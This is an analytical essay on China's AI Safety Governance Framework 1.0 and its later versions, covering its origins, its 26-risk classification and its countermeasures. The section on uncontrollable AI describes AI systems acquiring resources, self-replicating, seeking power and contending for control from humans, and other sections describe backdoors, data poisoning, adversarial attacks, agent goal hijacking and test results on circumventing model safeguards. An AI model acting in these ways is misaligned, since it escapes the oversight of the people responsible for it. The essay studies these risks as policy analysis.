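# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (September 2024)

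## What the Framework is and how it follows from China's 2023 initiative

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and how to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its technical standards for AI, released the Framework on 9 September 2024. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reports that the release took place at the Guangzhou main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, a nationwide event that promotes public awareness of cybersecurity.

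The Framework opens with principles, then sorts 26 risks into two classes, those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. It proposes technical countermeasures and ten governance measures to address them. It then gives guidelines for developers, service providers, general users and "users in key areas", meaning government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and bodies whose work affects public safety or health. A table at the end matches the risks to the measures. TC260 wrote that the control measures would need continuous updating as the technology and people's perception of its risks changed.

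The Framework is not legally binding. DataGuidance's legal overview, *China*, classes it as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. TC260 itself spoke of "technical guidance", Qiu (2024) reported in China Daily's *Governance framework promotes AI security*. The English text relies on the word "should" and contains no penalties. A company in China might still want to read it closely. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third version is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

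### TC260, its regulator and its drafters

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which formed it, but its relationship with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator of the internet, data and AI, matters more for AI policy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, places TC260 among the organisations under the CAC. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, says the CAC orchestrated the 2024 release. It suggests that the CAC, which has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, uses the committee's technical documents to keep its influence in the meantime.

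It is unclear who wrote version 1.0, as the English text lists no drafters. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the work and gathered input from across the AI community, but it names no contributors. The article also wrongly attributes to version 1.0 a class of risks that TC260 added only a year later, so it needs some care as a source. There is better evidence for related documents. A TC260 standard on generative AI names its drafting organisations, including the China Electronics Standardization Institute, several universities, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Sheehan and Singer also found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. The same group of organisations may well have contributed to version 1.0, but no published list confirms this.

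The later versions came out at the same yearly event. TC260 and CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under CAC guidance.

### The word anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) in the Framework's title covers both safety from accidents and security against attack or political threat, so a translator has to choose between the two each time it occurs. TC260's English title uses "safety", while Xinhua and China Daily wrote of "security governance" in their English coverage of the release. The translation also varies within the English text. In one sentence under the first principle, TC260 undertakes to ensure "AI safety" and to act on risks that threaten "national security".

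The Framework lists models that make things up, stolen parameters, politically harmful content and foreign export restrictions together because all of them are matters of *anquan*. It also covers keeping advanced systems from harming people, which is what some readers mainly understand by "AI safety", but only in a few of its 26 entries.

### The Initiative of October 2023

TC260 states in the Framework's opening paragraph that it drew up the document "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative". Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. Zhang (2023) sent the text to the United Nations in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asking the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document.

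The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, consists of a preamble and eleven suggestions, most of them addressed to states. China proposes that AI should serve human welfare and that countries should respect one another's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI products. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It also holds that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop AI, and that none should form "exclusive groups" or disrupt the supply chain to hold others back. No country is named, but American controls on the export of advanced chips are the obvious target. Other suggestions are closer to domestic regulation and cover risk-based testing, protection of personal data, avoidance of discrimination, and ethical review. The last one covers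 a larger voice for developing countries and an international institution for AI under the United Nations.

This diplomatic text reached a standards committee in about two weeks. At TC260's Standards Week in early November 2023, Gao Lin, who directs the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for writing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that when the Framework came out ten months later, Gao called it one of the year's "landmark achievements" and said that it refined and deepened three ideas from the Initiative: tiered classification, agile governance and shared governance.

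### The two texts compared

Officials therefore explicitly linked the 2023 initiative and the Framework to each other. A comparison of their clauses supports this link and also shows where TC260 departed from the initiative.

| Matter | Initiative (October 2023) | Framework (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| "People-centered approach" and AI for good | First and third suggestions | Opening paragraph; again in 5.4 and in the guidelines for developers |
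| Development and security | "Equal emphasis" on both, in the preamble | Same phrase, first in the list of commitments |
| Agile governance | Part of the fifth suggestion | Principle 1.2 |
| Tiered management | Testing by risk level, "tiered and category-based management" | 5.1, with registration of powerful or sensitive systems |
| Non-discrimination | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender "etc." | 4.2.4(a), which adds region, age, occupation and health |
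| Open source | A matter of equal rights between countries | 5.5, a matter of supply chain security |
| Supply-chain coercion | Opposition to monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | 3.1.3(c), one of the 26 risks |
| Interference in other countries | Opposition in the second suggestion | 3.2.3(b), under "cognitive warfare" |
| Human control of AI | A duty of research and development bodies | 6.3(h), a duty of users in key areas |
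| Institution within the UN framework | Support for discussions on establishing one | 5.10, support for building one |
| Military AI | Call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" | Absent |
| Climate and biodiversity | Support for AI's role in tackling both | Absent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Absent | 3.2.2(c) and several countermeasures |
| AI seizing control from humans | Absent | 3.2.4(c) |

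TC260 took some passages from the Initiative almost word for word. Both English texts use the same wording to call for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms" and to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". In the Initiative, the call for open source appears alongside the equal right of all countries to develop AI. In the Framework, TC260 moved it into a measure on supply chain security, next to the joint development of chips, frameworks and software, where sharing code becomes a way to depend less on foreign suppliers.

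The Framework also turns China's 2023 diplomatic objection to supply-chain coercion into a listed risk from AI systems, with advice to consider where chips, software and tools come from. TC260 tells those who provide models and algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements (4.1.2(f)), presumably China's own. This is somewhat awkward, since the Framework lists other countries' "export restrictions" as a danger. China seems to object only to "unilateral" and "coercive" measures, but TC260 does not explain how to tell those from legitimate ones.

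Of the ideas the two documents share, only human control is arguably weaker in the Framework. The Initiative asked research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Framework's closest equivalent applies to government departments, infrastructure operators and similar users, who should keep AI products under human authorisation and control. Its guidelines for developers have no such line. TC260 instead asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep value and ethical risks controllable, which is a narrower request.

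The omissions probably reflect TC260's remit. It is a civilian cybersecurity committee that does not set policy for armed forces, and AI's usefulness against climate change is not a safety risk. The additions show that the Framework did more than restate China's diplomatic position. The Initiative mentioned misuse by terrorists and organised criminals but did not name any weapons. The Framework named nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also included the possibility, absent from the Initiative, that AI might one day try to take control from humans.

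### The principles and their order of priority

The Framework sets out TC260's four principles for governing AI. The first, to be "inclusive and prudent", encourages research and innovation and reserves intervention for risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe the rights of individuals. Under the second, agile governance, the authorities track the technology closely, look for risks both in the technology and in its application, and adjust their measures as risks change. The Framework's two-part classification of risks comes from this distinction between the technology and its application.

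The third principle combines technology with management, because engineering fixes alone are not enough. TC260 wants developers, service providers and users each to take responsibility for their part, alongside government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny. The fourth principle promotes international cooperation through the exchange of best practices, open platforms, and dialogue towards a global governance system based on broad consensus.

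A list of eleven commitments comes before these four. It is harder to follow because its first three items, taken literally, rank development and safety differently. The first repeats the Initiative's equal emphasis on development and security. The second puts development first, with a commitment to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". The third puts safety first, making the prevention of AI safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". Journalists who covered the release reported different priorities. MLex wrote that the Framework gave priority to innovative development, while Qiu wrote that it encouraged innovation "while prioritizing the prevention and mitigation of AI security risks".

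The two ideas conflict less in the Chinese wording. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps both in a single sentence, calling innovation the 第一要务 ("first task") and risk prevention the 出发点和落脚点 (literally "starting point and landing point"). The second expression is a stock phrase in Chinese official prose for the purpose a piece of work should serve. On a charitable reading, then, innovation is the country's goal for AI, and risk prevention is the specific purpose of safety governance.

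That reading removes the contradiction in the wording, but the Framework still gives no guidance on which consideration should take priority when a powerful new model is both commercially valuable and dangerous. TC260 sets no level of risk at which a developer should delay or abandon a model. The closest it comes is promising "timely measures" under the first principle, but it leaves the authorities to decide what those measures would be. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". TC260 has given risk slightly more weight since the first version. In version 2.0, published in September 2025, it added a fifth principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. It kept that principle in version 3.0, which also lists threats to human survival among the reasons to intervene.

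### Diplomacy or domestic guidance

Because the Framework follows from a foreign-policy statement, it could be read as diplomacy too. Sheehan and Singer think it matters a good deal whether its main audience is abroad or at home. A foreign audience would make the document part of China's AI diplomacy, while a domestic one would make its list of risks more likely to reflect what Chinese officials and experts believe and to indicate coming standards and rules. Their article is about version 2.0, but much of their evidence applies to the first version.

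Some of that evidence favours the diplomatic reading. TC260 said it aimed to promote consensus among governments and international organisations, published an official English translation, and called for cross-border cooperation. In section 5.10, it proposed studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more say. SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes the Framework as a neutral, adaptable "toolbox" well suited to adoption by other countries.

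Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the Framework's audience is mainly domestic. They note that the CAC released version 2.0 during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. Similarly, in 2024, two weeks after the Framework's release in Guangzhou, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went to the UN Summit of the Future and announced a separate plan on AI capacity-building for developing countries, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

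Their other main argument is that the Framework has driven standards within China. In January 2025, four months after its release, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. This is good evidence that the Framework had a domestic purpose, but weaker evidence that it influenced the standards. SESEC reports that TC260 had begun drafting its system of AI safety standards by June 2024, before the Framework was published, and MLex notes that the committee had issued a guide to labelling in 2023. More likely, the Framework and the standards came from the same programme of work, which the Framework outlined publicly.

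Most of the text also seems written for use inside China. TC260 advises government departments and infrastructure operators to choose strong passwords and turn on multi-factor authentication, and tells service providers to report incidents to the "competent authorities". Such advice has little diplomatic value. The evidence better supports the view that the Framework is mainly for domestic use, though the principles and the clause on international cooperation are the parts most likely meant for foreign governments to notice. Chinese regulators may not pursue all 26 risks equally. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue.

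## How the Framework classifies risks

At the start of the Framework's third section, TC260 traces AI safety risks to "inherent technical flaws as well as misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI". The Framework bases its two risk categories on this distinction. Inherent risks come from technical flaws and exist regardless of who uses the technology. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly, improperly or with bad intent.

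TC260 subdivides inherent risks by the part of the technology they affect, and application risks mostly by where the harm occurs. Each class has 13 entries. The table lists them under shortened names, with the Framework's clause numbers.

| Class | Group | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms (3.1.1) | (a) explainability; (b) bias and discrimination; (c) robustness; (d) stealing and tampering; (e) unreliable output; (f) adversarial attack |
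| Inherent | Data (3.1.2) | (a) illegal collection and use; (b) improper content and poisoning in training data; (c) unregulated annotation; (d) leakage |
| Inherent | AI systems (3.1.3) | (a) defects and backdoors; (b) computing infrastructure; (c) supply chain |
| Application | Cyberspace (3.2.1) | (a) information and content safety; (b) confusing facts, misleading users and bypassing authentication; (c) leakage through improper use; (d) cyberattacks; (e) security flaws spread by model reuse |
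| Application | Real world (3.2.2) | (a) threats to economic and social security; (b) crime; (c) misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
| Application | Cognitive (3.2.3) | (a) stronger "information cocoons"; (b) cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical (3.2.4) | (a) social discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; (b) challenges to traditional social order; (c) AI becoming uncontrollable |

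### Inherent risks

Some of the risks from models and algorithms are common weaknesses of machine learning. Poor explainability means that nobody can fully trace how a model reached its output, so a bank may be unable to tell a customer why its model rejected a loan application. Poor robustness means that a model may fail when conditions change, as when a driving system trained only on clear-weather images is used in fog. "Unreliable output" refers to hallucinations, in which a model presents false or unreasonable content as fact, such as a citation of a nonexistent court case.

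Attackers can also exploit models. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model misread it. A few stickers on a road sign may be enough. The entry on stealing and tampering covers a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), structure and functions. An attacker may copy these, or use an inversion attack to reconstruct protected information from the model's answers. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness or behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it.

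The first risk in the data group is that companies collect personal information without consent. Training data may also contain false, biased or pirated material, and attackers may poison it by inserting or changing examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. For example, a spammer could add mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data to teach it to let certain messages through. TC260 also worries about incomplete instructions, incapable annotators and mistakes in annotation, the labelling of examples for a model to learn from. Data may also leak, including through "deceptive interactions", as when a user tricks a chatbot into revealing someone else's details.

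The systems group covers what surrounds the model. Toolkits, programming interfaces and execution platforms may contain vulnerabilities or deliberate backdoors. Intruders may use up a company's computing resources, perhaps by running their own programs on its AI chips, and security threats may spread between linked computing centres. The last risk listed is that foreign governments may cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

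### Application risks

The cyberspace group is the largest and most varied on this side. It covers harmful content, unlabelled output that people mistake for human work, and fake faces or voices that defeat identity checks. It also covers employees pasting confidential documents into AI services, cyberattacks, and security flaws that pass from a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt) to the products built on it.

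TC260's category of real-world risks covers AI in finance, energy, telecommunications, traffic and medicine, where a failure could cause deaths or financial losses. The category also includes crime and dual-use items, which are goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, such as those needed for biological weapons.

The two cognitive risks concern what people see and believe. An "information cocoon", more often called a filter bubble in English, forms when a service learns what a person prefers and shows them little else. Someone who reads a few articles against a vaccine may soon see hardly anything in its favour. Cognitive warfare is the use of fake news, images and social media bots to shape public opinion, including in other countries.

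TC260 defines ethical risks broadly to include discrimination against groups that AI has profiled, a growing gap between regions with and without good AI, upheaval in the social order, and AI that escapes human control.

### Cases that test the division

The Framework assigns malicious use to the application side but classes several risks involving attackers as inherent, probably because TC260 separates attacks on AI from attacks that use AI. Poisoning and adversarial examples exploit weaknesses in a model, whereas a criminal who writes phishing emails with AI may be using a model that works as intended. Most of the entries on attackers fit this reading, though other cases are harder to classify.

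Bias appears in both classes. As an inherent risk (3.1.1(b)), it enters through designers' preferences or poor data. For example, a hiring model trained on a company's past decisions might learn to mark down women. As an ethical risk (3.2.4(a)), it comes from using AI to profile people by behaviour, status or personality and then treating them worse. The rule is useful here because the causes and remedies differ. A company could remove every bias from its model and still use it to discriminate. However, TC260 also lists discrimination in AI-generated material under content safety (3.2.1(a)), and a biased model can produce such material for a user who has done nothing wrong.

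Foreign export restrictions (3.1.3(c)) fit neither half of the rule, because a government ban on selling advanced chips involves no flaw in the chips and no misuse of AI. TC260 presumably put the restrictions among the inherent risks because chips, software and tools are parts of an AI system. If so, "inherent" in practice means something closer to "affecting the components of AI", which is much broader than a technical flaw and treats a trade dispute as a property of the technology.

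Flaws inherited from a foundation model (3.2.1(e)) are the opposite case, because they are technical but TC260 treats them as an application risk. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on medical records may inherit a security weakness without misusing anything. TC260 seems to have classified these flaws by when they spread, which is when someone builds a product on the model, rather than by where they began. It did not do this consistently, since it counts flaws in software toolkits as inherent risks (3.1.3(a)) although they reach later products in much the same way.

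The Framework classifies the tendency to hallucinate as an inherent risk (3.1.1(e)) and the harm that hallucinations cause people as an application risk. If a diagnostic system invents a finding and a patient receives the wrong treatment, the harm belongs under 3.2.2(a), where TC260 names hallucinations as a threat to personal safety, even if the doctor used the system as its makers intended. The application class therefore includes the consequences of technical flaws as well as misuse, and one event can fall under two entries. AI becoming uncontrollable (3.2.4(c)) is another application risk that need not involve misuse.

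These overlaps do little harm in a guidance document, but they mean that the 26 entries should not be counted as 26 separate dangers. They arise partly because TC260 records both causes and harms in a single tree. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database drawn from many earlier classifications, labels each risk by its cause, including whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the outcome was intentional, and separately by its subject, such as privacy or misinformation. The patient's case would need only one entry there, with two sets of labels.

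A smaller fix would be to reword the rule. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of language models into the same two classes as TC260, but trace them to a model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside world. "Interaction" covers the hospital example better than "misuse" because it does not require anyone to have used the system wrongly. It would not help with export restrictions.

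### Chinese priorities and familiar risks

Much of the list is also standard in other countries, including bias, privacy, misinformation and system security. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) identifies a split between technical and non-technical risks as a common feature of AI risk frameworks, and TC260's division is similar.

The most serious risks also overlap with European ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares the Framework's categories with the four "systemic risks" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each has at least a rough counterpart among the Framework's 26 risks, all of them application risks. The inherent class therefore contains little about catastrophe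 and mostly covers engineering, data and security problems.

The Framework's closest match for harmful manipulation is cognitive warfare. TC260 describes the damage largely as interference in countries' internal affairs, "social systems, and social order", and as a threat to sovereignty. It also warns of bots that gain "discourse power", a common term in Chinese political writing for the ability to get one's account of events accepted. A Western list might also include fake videos, but would more likely describe the harm as harm to voters or elections.

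In the entry on content safety, TC260 mentions "ideological security", which means protecting the Communist Party's official ideology from challenge. *China releases AI safety governance framework*, by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), interprets the Framework as encouraging companies to screen out information inconsistent with "China's core ideology of socialism". This goes beyond the wording of the English text, which never mentions socialism, but it is a sensible reading for a company in China, which has to follow the country's binding content rules anyway.

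The entry on "traditional social order" is harder to interpret. TC260 warns that AI may change "production tools and relations", a phrase from Marxist economics, and transform traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education". It does not explain how AI would affect views on fertility, a sensitive subject for a government that wants more births. Sheehan and Singer call the entry's reference to labour brief and ambiguous. Other countries' risk lists often include job losses, but TC260 presents them as a danger to social stability and hardly mentions the workers.

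### No order of importance

Version 1.0 does not rank its risks by likelihood or severity. For example, it gives a short paragraph to annotators' mistakes and a similar one to AI that tries to seize control from humans. DLA Piper contrasts this approach with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, and sets requirements for each level.

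In the English text, TC260 calls a risk "serious" or "significant" in only three of the 26 entries, those on backdoors, supply chains and dual-use items. This may suggest emphasis, but it is too little evidence for ranking the risks, particularly as TC260 does not define either word.

A company with a limited budget can use the list to check for overlooked risks, but the list doesn't help it decide which to fix first. Jia and colleagues tried to address this for language models. They had AI and human experts analyse real incidents together, then graded the main types of risk as high, medium or low using a modified version of DREAD, a cybersecurity method for scoring threats. TC260 introduced five risk levels in version 2.0 of the Framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

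### Derivative risks in version 2.0

Version 2.0 kept the inherent and application classes and added a third, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes Version 2.0's warnings about falling demand for traditional labour, computing centres' use of electricity, land and water, and users' emotional dependence on human-like AI. Version 1.0 lists neither resource use nor emotional dependence as a risk, although its guidelines advise users to prevent addiction among minors.

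The new class also includes material from the ethical group. The passages Jiang quotes on the traditional social order and on AI competing with humanity for control closely follow the wording of version 1.0, and SESEC lists the amplification of bias among the derivative risks. The new class was an improvement because AI can upset a labour market even when everyone uses it as intended, so such effects never fitted well in a class that TC260 had defined by misuse.

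Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of these risks is that flaws in an open model spread to the products built on it. Section 3.2.1(e) of version 1.0 already contained the basic idea, but TC260 had not connected it with open models.

In version 3.0, TC260 changed its basis for classifying risks to cover all three classes. As a product of information technology, AI has defects in its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, which cause inherent risks. As a tool, it can be misused. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and may even escape human control. The English contents page calls this last class both "secondary" and "derivative". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*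 (2026) places the three Chinese classes alongside those of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The two schemes now look broadly alike, more so than when TC260 had only two classes.

### Agents and physical machines in version 3.0

The inherent class grew from 13 entries in version 1.0 to 17 in version 3.0. The additions include inaccurate output about individuals, defects in synthetic data, and models with unreliable safety mechanisms. Synthetic data is artificially generated material that developers use for training, and it can build up errors over time. On the last of these additions, TC260 notes that people can strip the safeguards from an open-source model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Bias, hallucination and foreign export controls all remain inherent risks, so the rewritten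 rule did not resolve how to classify a trade restriction.

The larger change is on the application side, where the list now opens with separate groups for AI agents and embodied AI. An agent is a system that carries out tasks of several steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or an email account. TC260 gives agents four entries:

- An agent may have more access than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
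- It may misunderstand its instructions or pursue a goal that someone has hijacked.
- Its tools may be compromised.
- Attackers may corrupt or steal its stored memory.

Version 1.0 mentioned self-driving cars only as an example in its entry on economic and social security. Version 3.0 has four entries on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other physical machines. They cover what the machines perceive, how they move, how they interact with people, and how they work in groups. The last entry concerns chain reactions, such as one faulty robot or a weakness in shared software stopping a warehouse's whole fleet.

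Wen Yuheng, the law scholar China Daily quoted on version 3.0, explained the change by saying that agents' actions in virtual space now have a tangible impact in the real world. This undermines the older arrangement, which grouped cyberspace and real-world risks separately, because an agent that can read email and operate factory equipment poses risks in both groups.

The classification problem with hallucinations also appears in the new groups. TC260 attributes agents' planning errors partly to limits in the agents' design, and robot accidents partly to hallucinated decisions, faulty control algorithms and broken hardware. These causes are technical flaws under TC260's own rule, but it lists the errors and accidents as application risks.

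## Misuse and loss of control

The Framework covers the most dangerous risks it identifies in four short entries, all listed under application risks. Three concern the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, crime or weapons, and the fourth concerns AI escaping human control.

### Cyberattacks, crime and weapons

The entry on cyberattacks (3.2.1(d)) covers AI that attacks automatically or makes human attackers more efficient. TC260 lists finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, scanning networks, sending phishing emails, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). It warns that AI could enable less skilled people to carry out attacks and make systems harder to defend.

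The entry on crime (3.2.2(b)) is the vaguest of the three. TC260 mentions terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, and suggests that AI could teach criminal techniques, conceal illicit acts or create tools for crime. It calls these activities "traditional", so the entry concerns AI's help with existing kinds of crime. It doesn't mention fraud, although another entry covers fake voices and faces that defeat identity checks.

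TC260 puts weapons under the "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" (3.2.2(c)). It fears that AI will greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. Hacking also appears in an earlier entry, apparently because TC260 divides it by scale. The earlier entry resembles ordinary cybercrime, while TC260 treats cyber weapons as a threat to national security.

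### Measures against misuse

In the Framework's closing table, the entries on crime and weapons list the same two countermeasures. Under the first (4.2.2(a)), providers should limit a service to what its users need and remove features that people might abuse. The second (4.2.2(b)) is to improve tracing of how customers use AI, so that nobody uses it to make weapons of mass destruction. Export controls on sensitive goods work similarly, in that a seller of machine tools may have to find out what the buyer intends to make.

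Restricting and tracing a model's use are measures that suit a company running the model on its own servers. A bank, for example, can confine its chatbot to questions about banking. A general-purpose model has no such natural limits. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer can neither restrict nor trace what they do with it. This gap is large in China, where developers have released the parameters of many models.

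Tests a year later suggest that safeguards against abuse were still weak. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the results from November 2025, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to get around their safeguards. CAICT rated two models as high risk and nine as medium.

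TC260 also asks developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training (4.1.2(c)). This is the Framework's most direct request to developers about weapons, but the table lists it beside improper training content and data leakage rather than the weapons entry, probably because TC260 sorted the measures by the part of the system they apply to. A developer who followed the whole document would still exclude the data, but someone who only looked up weapons in the table would miss the measure. Developers must also decide for themselves which data is "sensitive", which is difficult because much of the underlying science is ordinary chemistry and biology.

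The table's only measure against cyberattacks is a mechanism to stop people interfering with a model while it runs (4.2.1(a)). This protects the model, so it might stop someone manipulating it into ignoring its safeguards, but it would not stop a criminal using an unaltered model. The governance measures go further, calling for control over end uses and requirements on particular users (5.1).

### AI becoming uncontrollable

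The last of the 26 entries (3.2.4(c)) is a single sentence with five elements. The first is that AI might autonomously acquire external resources, which could mean computing power, money or access that nobody gave it. The second is self-replication, where a model that copied its parameters and software to other machines would still exist if people switched off the original.

The third element, becoming self-aware, differs from the others because it is a state rather than an action. TC260 does not say whether the term means consciousness or only a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Consciousness does not seem necessary for the other elements, since computer worms have copied themselves for decades without it. Other Chinese bodies also use the term loosely. CAICT's discussion of AI self-awareness, for example, cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language,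 which is weak evidence of awareness in either sense.

The fourth element is "seeking for external power". The Chinese text of version 2.0 uses 权力, which means power in the sense of authority. An AI system might seek it by gaining influence over officials or taking over accounts that issue orders. The last element is an attempt to seize control from humans. TC260 does not explain why AI would attempt this, how likely it is to succeed, or what would happen to people if it did.

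The English text of version 1.0 states that "there is a risk" of all this. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study from Tsinghua University's security and strategy centre (CISS), quotes the Chinese text of version 2.0, which is more guarded. It begins with 不排除, "it cannot be ruled out", which its English version reduces to "may". It also adds a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence as the starting point. The five elements then follow in the same order as in version 1.0, so the Chinese wording of 2024 may well have been similarly cautious. The verb in the last element, 争夺, means "contend for" and is milder than "seize". TC260 was describing a possibility to guard against, not making a forecast.

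### Other meanings of "loss of control"

TC260 also uses "loss of control" in its entry on economic and social security (3.2.2(a)), where it means an ordinary system failure. The entry lists it with degraded performance and interruption as a result of improper use or an outside attack. For example, a hacked self-driving car might stop responding to steering commands, even though its AI is not trying to escape human control.

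Version 2.0 added a third meaning, which concerns missiles and weapons of mass destruction. In this sense, the knowledge and skills behind such weapons get out of control and people misuse them. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the Tsinghua glossary, notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. Li proposes defining it as a system failing to operate as humans intended, or humans being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene. Both the hacked car and an AI system that seized power would meet this definition. The Framework's two entries are easier to tell apart by cause, since one involves misuse or attack and the other involves the AI's own conduct.

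The table's only technical countermeasure for 3.2.2(a), the risk that covers self-driving cars, is tracing end uses to prevent weapons manufacture, which would not protect a passenger. Emergency controls would be more useful, but TC260 assigned them to the ethical risks, which looks like a mistake.

TC260 doesn't explain why it classed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk or listed it last. The Framework does not rank its risks, so the position alone does not make it the least important. TC260 may have put it last because it is the most distant danger, as it is the only entry with "in the future" in its title. There was also a precedent for treating human control as a matter of ethics. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, finds an early call to keep AI "always under human control" in ethical norms that a science ministry committee issued in 2021. The Initiative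 repeated it two years later. A drawback of the classification is that it separates the risk from the model and algorithm problems that TC260 expects developers to fix.

### Emergency controls and their limits

The table lists one technical countermeasure for uncontrollable AI (4.2.4(b)), under which AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety or health should have efficient emergency management and control measures. TC260 does not describe these measures, but a switch that disconnects the AI and lets staff take over would presumably qualify. The table also lists this countermeasure for upheaval in the traditional social order, though it is unclear what an operator would switch off in that case.

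Emergency controls make sense for a power company, which needs to keep running whether its AI has malfunctioned or turned hostile. But they don't cover the period before the company buys the system, when the AI could copy itself or acquire resources inside a developer's data centre. The Framework's call for human control has the same limitation, because TC260 addresses it to users in key areas rather than to developers. TC260 also asks these users to avoid relying completely on AI and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

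Soon after the framework's release, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, assessed it in AI Safety in China. It credited TC260 with including dual-use misuse and uncontrollable AI, but judged that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". This criticism is hard to dispute for uncontrollable AI, but somewhat harsh for weapons, given the measures on training data and end uses.

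The Framework's governance measures are reasonable foundations, but none of them specifies what a developer should do on discovering that a model can copy itself. The measures Concordia AI mentioned include research on explainability, the sharing of information about safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards. Registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity (5.1) could also help the authorities identify which models to watch. The Framework calls for regular safety tests but doesn't name any dangerous ability to test for. The idea of such testing was available in 2024, since Britain and the United States had already founded institutes to advance it for the most capable models.

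### How far Chinese thinking had changed

Sheehan published his article two weeks before the Framework appeared, but its argument is relevant to how seriously to take these entries. He saw "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials had come to share international concerns about catastrophic risks. He cited Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University who co-wrote a 2023 paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on risks from advanced AI that year, though Sheehan allowed that it might have done so to keep its place in international discussions.

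Sheehan's most important evidence was a major policy decision from July 2024, in which the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. He noted that the call appeared near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while the decision dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He inferred from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. He was cautious about this inference because an official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs and privacy but not the dangers of advanced AI.

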